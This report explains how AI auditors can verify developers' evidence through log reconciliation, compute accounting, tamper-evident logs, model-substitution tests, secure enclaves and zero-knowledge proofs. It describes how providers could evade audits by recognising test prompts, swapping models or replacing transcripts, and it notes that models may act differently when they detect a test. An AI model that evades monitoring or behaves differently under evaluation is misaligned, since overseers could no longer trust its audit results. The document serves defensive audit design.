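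The 14-day limit applies to registered firms of every size for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the software company Hanzo's *Meeting the PCAOB’s 14-Day Evidence Deadline*. A further amended version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* page, so a contract that adopts the standard should name the version.

Few of these rules bind AI auditors directly:

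| Rule | Main requirement | Does it bind an AI auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rules of Evidence 901 and 902 | Show that an item is what a party says it is | Only when a party uses the evidence in a US federal court |
| AS 1215 | Complete the file in 14 days; keep it for seven years | No, unless the contract adopts it |
| AB 1405 | Keep reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years | Yes, for registered auditors who carry out covered AI audits |
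| ISO/IEC 27037 and NIST guidance | Document, protect and verify evidence | No, unless a contract or another rule adopts them |

AB 1405 could make the voluntary standards more important. Auditors who register in California must submit a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards they apply, and the state will publish it, except for trade secrets. They must also follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. An auditor could therefore name ISO/IEC 27037 in its procedure, and a developer or regulator could check the custody records against that standard. Illinois's reference to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices could be used to argue that ISO/IEC 27037 applies there too, though a developer could reply that a standard for digital investigations isn't an auditing standard.

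## How can an auditor tell that the evidence was genuine and complete to begin with?

A custody record can show that a file hasn't changed since it was collected, but it can't show that the file was genuine and complete to begin with. If an engineer in the log dispute had deleted 200 embarrassing sessions before exporting the logs, every later hash would still match.

The auditor needs to know whether the logs are authentic, whether any are missing, and whether the model tested is the one customers use. Evidence can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a frontier lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer. That version's score may have been authentic, but readers did not see the other 26.

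### Finding what is missing

To find missing sessions, the auditor needs a second record of the same events, preferably one that other people keep for another purpose. Finance staff keep billing records, infrastructure staff keep records of which computers were assigned to which jobs, and security staff keep records of who opened which files. Someone who deletes a session from the agent logs may forget these other records or have no permission to change them.

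Suppose the developer exports 8,000 agent sessions for the 90 days. The auditor compares them with three other records (all the numbers are invented):

| Record | Who keeps it | Sessions | Difference from the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported agent logs | Log storage team | 8,000 | – |
| Bills | Finance team | 7,940 | 60 fewer, all free trials on the sales team's list |
| Job scheduler | Infrastructure team | 10,150 | 2,150 more: 150 crashed before the agent did anything, and 2,000 are unexplained |
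| Network records | The customer whose files the agent copied | 212 | None; the export also has 212 for this customer |

An auditor who checked only the bills and the customer's records would wrongly conclude that the export was complete, because neither covers the developer's internal use of its agents, which nobody pays for. The scheduler starts every agent, including those used internally, so its records show that a fifth of the 10,000 working sessions are missing from the export. The auditor should check the records in which a missing session would have left a trace.

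Matching totals can also mislead, because 40 missing sessions and 40 duplicates cancel out. Matching individual sessions is safer. If there are too many to match, the auditor can draw some at random from the scheduler and look for them in the export, much as the Hugging Face investigators checked their transcripts against the message board. In this example, 20 draws would have about a 99% chance of including a missing session. If the auditor drew 100 and found them all, it could be 95% confident that less than about 3% were missing.

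An auditor can test authenticity by drawing sessions from the export and looking for them in the scheduler, because an invented session would have no matching job. This test can't reveal omitted sessions, however many the auditor draws.

Access logs also show which files the developer's own staff opened when they investigated the incident, and the developer should be able to explain why any of those files are missing from the export. An engineer who describes what she looked at on the night of the incident may mention a log that nobody had listed.

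The auditor can also ask in the morning for the complete logs of one randomly chosen hour, due by noon, and later compare them with the main export. An engineer with a prepared query can answer in minutes, whereas falsifying records from several systems so that they agree takes much longer. A late answer may have an innocent cause, such as an outage, so the auditor should then pick another hour.

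All these checks are weaker if one person can edit every record. That makes the records of customers and outside cloud providers especially valuable.

### Accounting for computing power

Agent logs don't show whether the developer has trained a model it never told the auditor about. But training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should receive information about how computing power is allocated. The auditor can count the developer's chips from purchase records and cloud invoices, multiply by the hours in the period, subtract the chip-hours used by every declared job, and investigate what is left.

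Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days, they provide 216 million chip-hours. Declared jobs, repairs and idle time account for 95% of these, which leaves 10.8 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unexplained hours could have supplied

10.8 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a sixth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Illinois Act begins to apply. The gap is too small to hide the training of a new model at that threshold, but it could easily hide fine-tuning that changes how an existing model behaves. Accounting for computing power is therefore a reasonable check for large training runs but not for small ones.

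A developer could also rent chips through another company or label a training job as customer service. Electricity bills may help reveal undeclared chips at the developer's own sites. An auditor can look for mislabelled jobs by checking how chips are used over time, since training usually keeps a fixed group of chips busy for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day.

### Logs that are hard to rewrite

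It is easier to trust a log if the developer's software made it tamper-evident from the moment of creation:

1. The program that runs the agent numbers each entry and adds it to a hash chain.
2. It immediately sends the entry to a separate computer that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. This is an append-only log.
3. Every hour, that computer sends its latest hash to a custodian outside the company.
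4. When the auditor receives the logs, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the custodian's to see whether anyone has changed or removed an entry.

The custodian learns nothing about the logs' contents, and 90 days of hourly hashes take up about 69 kilobytes. The main expense is storing and protecting the second copy of the logs. Model size doesn't matter because the method protects the records, not the weights.

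Hashes held outside OpenAI would have let the Hugging Face investigators check whether agents had edited old entries on the message board. The agents could still have written false new messages or switched the logging off. If the log included a routine entry every minute, even when nothing happened, a gap would at least show that logging had stopped.

The auditor still has to trust that the program recorded events truthfully and that every agent was connected to it. The auditor can test the second assumption by comparing the log with the job scheduler's records.

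### Is the tested model the one in use?

An outsider who has a hash of the tested weights still can't see which weights the public service has loaded, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare the service's answers with the tested model's.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two versions of a model by giving both the same 25 Wikipedia extracts. It collected an average of ten continuations per extract from each version, each up to 50 tokens long, and counted how often two continuations had the same token in the same position. If continuations from one version resemble each other more than they resemble the other version's, the two versions probably differ.

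Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With those 250 answers from each side, the test detected compression or watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials, on models with up to 70 billion weights. It detected fp16, a mild form of compression, much less often. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It always distinguished models from different families, but it told the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 apart in only 75% of trials. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

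An auditor who ran this test every week would get two or three false alarms a year even if the developer had changed nothing, so an alarm is a reason to ask the developer what changed rather than a finding in itself.

A frontier model usually has no public copy to compare with, so the auditor can make a reference by saving the model's answers during the audit and putting the same prompts to the public service after release. The settings must be the same both times, and *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies legitimate differences in settings as the main obstacle to such tests.

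A provider can also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* looks for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. A legitimate change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. Other tests that had to tolerate the same settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution in 200 requests. To use this method on a secret model, an auditor would need the model's word probabilities, which ordinary customers often can't get.

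Cheating is harder to catch if the provider can recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Fingerprinting methods such as LLMmap have this weakness. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), LLMmap uses eight crafted prompts to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. An auditor should mix crafted prompts with ordinary ones and send them all from accounts that the developer can't link to the audit.

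Most of this research concerns companies that resell access to other people's models and have a financial motive to switch secretly to a cheaper one. The 16 services tested in *KBF* (2026) charged between $0.05 and $5 per million input tokens, so the savings can be large. A frontier developer is more likely to change its own model after the audit for ordinary reasons, such as speed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* argues that routine changes can mean an evaluation no longer applies to the service, even when the provider believes it is still offering the same model.

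Auditors can watch for such changes, but frequent testing is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a project that benchmarked five services and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's method is meant to cost less because it uses only the first word of each answer. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a cheap monitor raised an alarm, auditors could run a fuller check before a conclusion lapses.

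Passing a test proves less than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial resellers and cautions that the test compares only the sampled answers and can't certify that a provider is serving the right model. In a safety audit, the difference that matters may appear only in response to one rare request.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave gives stronger evidence of what ran. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. This signed statement is called an attestation, and anyone can check it against the manufacturer's certificates. A developer and an auditor can each put secrets into the enclave, then run a test and take out only the result.

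OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe four steps:

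1. Each side provided a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real one.
2. Both sides reviewed the code, could check the attestation, and approved the test.
3. The model and the data travelled to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the test ran.
4. The researcher received the result, and the enclave erased its contents and shut down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the pilot didn't achieve the central goal of protecting both sides' real secrets. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally keep secret. Transferring the assets and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

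*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that also covers use of the model after the test. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. Customers later send their prompts to a second enclave, which loads only a model with the attested hash and signs each answer, so they can check that an answer came from the audited model. This is much better evidence than a statistical test, but the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves permanently.

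Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because its enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. It ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 2.2 times as expensive as ordinary processors and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The 21.7-fold GPU overhead that they quote matches the ratio of the price without an enclave to the GPU price. A test of a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. They expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

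The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. An attestation can prove that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The auditor should state in the conclusion which version ran.

The first enclave test of a frontier developer's secret model followed in 2026. Brundage's organisation AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) compared the arrangement to an exam whose questions students can't see beforehand. The arrangement also makes it harder for a developer to try 27 versions and publish the best, because the developer can't practise on the questions.

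Both sides might also want to hide some of their code. The design allows this if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Rewriting all of Gemini's software to meet this requirement was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

| Trial | Model | Computing cost | Whom the parties still had to trust |
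|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2, as a stand-in | 71 seconds for five rows of data, including transfers | The chip makers, and the attestation services of NVIDIA and Microsoft |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, compressed | 2.2 times ordinary processors; about 48 times a GPU | Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology |
| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU | Under 5% extra, a figure taken from NVIDIA and not measured in the trial | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |

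The weakest part of the 2026 trial is that Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider as long as the provider and the chip maker don't collude. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in the company. An auditor who suspects a developer of cheating should use another company's cloud and have someone else verify the attestation.

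Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers would give more confidence in the result, because an attacker would have to break them all to fake it. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the secrets would then be less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak them. Researchers have already found ways to attack several kinds of enclave.

Model size is another limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need at least 25 H100s just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of enclaves next. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost, which is consistent with the 28 minutes in the first pilot.

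An enclave shows which model was tested, but not whether customers get the same one, unless the developer also runs the customer-facing model in an enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even authentic results may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a hash that commits it to certain weights. It then runs the model on the auditor's question and computes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor check that those weights produced the answer without learning anything else about them. The auditor would still have to rely on the mathematics and the software that implements it, and would need to find out whether the committed weights are the ones customers use.

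Such proofs are slower, by orders of magnitude according to Schnabl and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues think both proofs and enclaves must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large computations. For now, enclaves are more practical. If proofs become fast enough for single answers, an auditor could demand them for a few randomly chosen answers and would probably catch a developer that had faked many.

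### When the developer supplies the answers

Without an enclave or a proof, an auditor who tests a model through the developer's interface sees only the answers the developer sends back. Research on manipulated audits shows that a dishonest developer may need to change very little.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a fairness audit that compares how often a system approves people from two groups. With 400 questions, 200 about each group, the provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Changing one refusal to an approval raises the lower approval rate by half a point, and changing one approval to a refusal in the other group reduces the higher rate by half a point.

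The auditor can include questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from asking them through the public interface. But if the provider changes only two of the 400 answers at random, an auditor with 20 such questions has about a 10% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance, which would make the audit almost unnecessary. The paper instead proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the audit's questions.

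Another approach is to train a detector to recognise false answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained 1,500 small models on artificial data to sort inputs described by five numbers into two classes. It used about 1,050 of these models to teach a detector to notice when a developer returns the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked.

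That method would be hard to apply to frontier models, because nobody can train a thousand of them for practice. Their answers are also long and partly random, which makes it easier for a dishonest developer to hide a change and leaves the auditor with fewer questions that have one known answer. The arithmetic about changed answers still applies, because it doesn't depend on model size. If an agent enters a forbidden folder in 2 of 400 test runs, a developer that replaces those two transcripts can make the agent appear never to enter it. Asking more questions through the same interface won't solve this, because the developer can replace those answers too. An auditor with reason to suspect manipulation should run the agent where the developer can't alter the output, and record the results directly.
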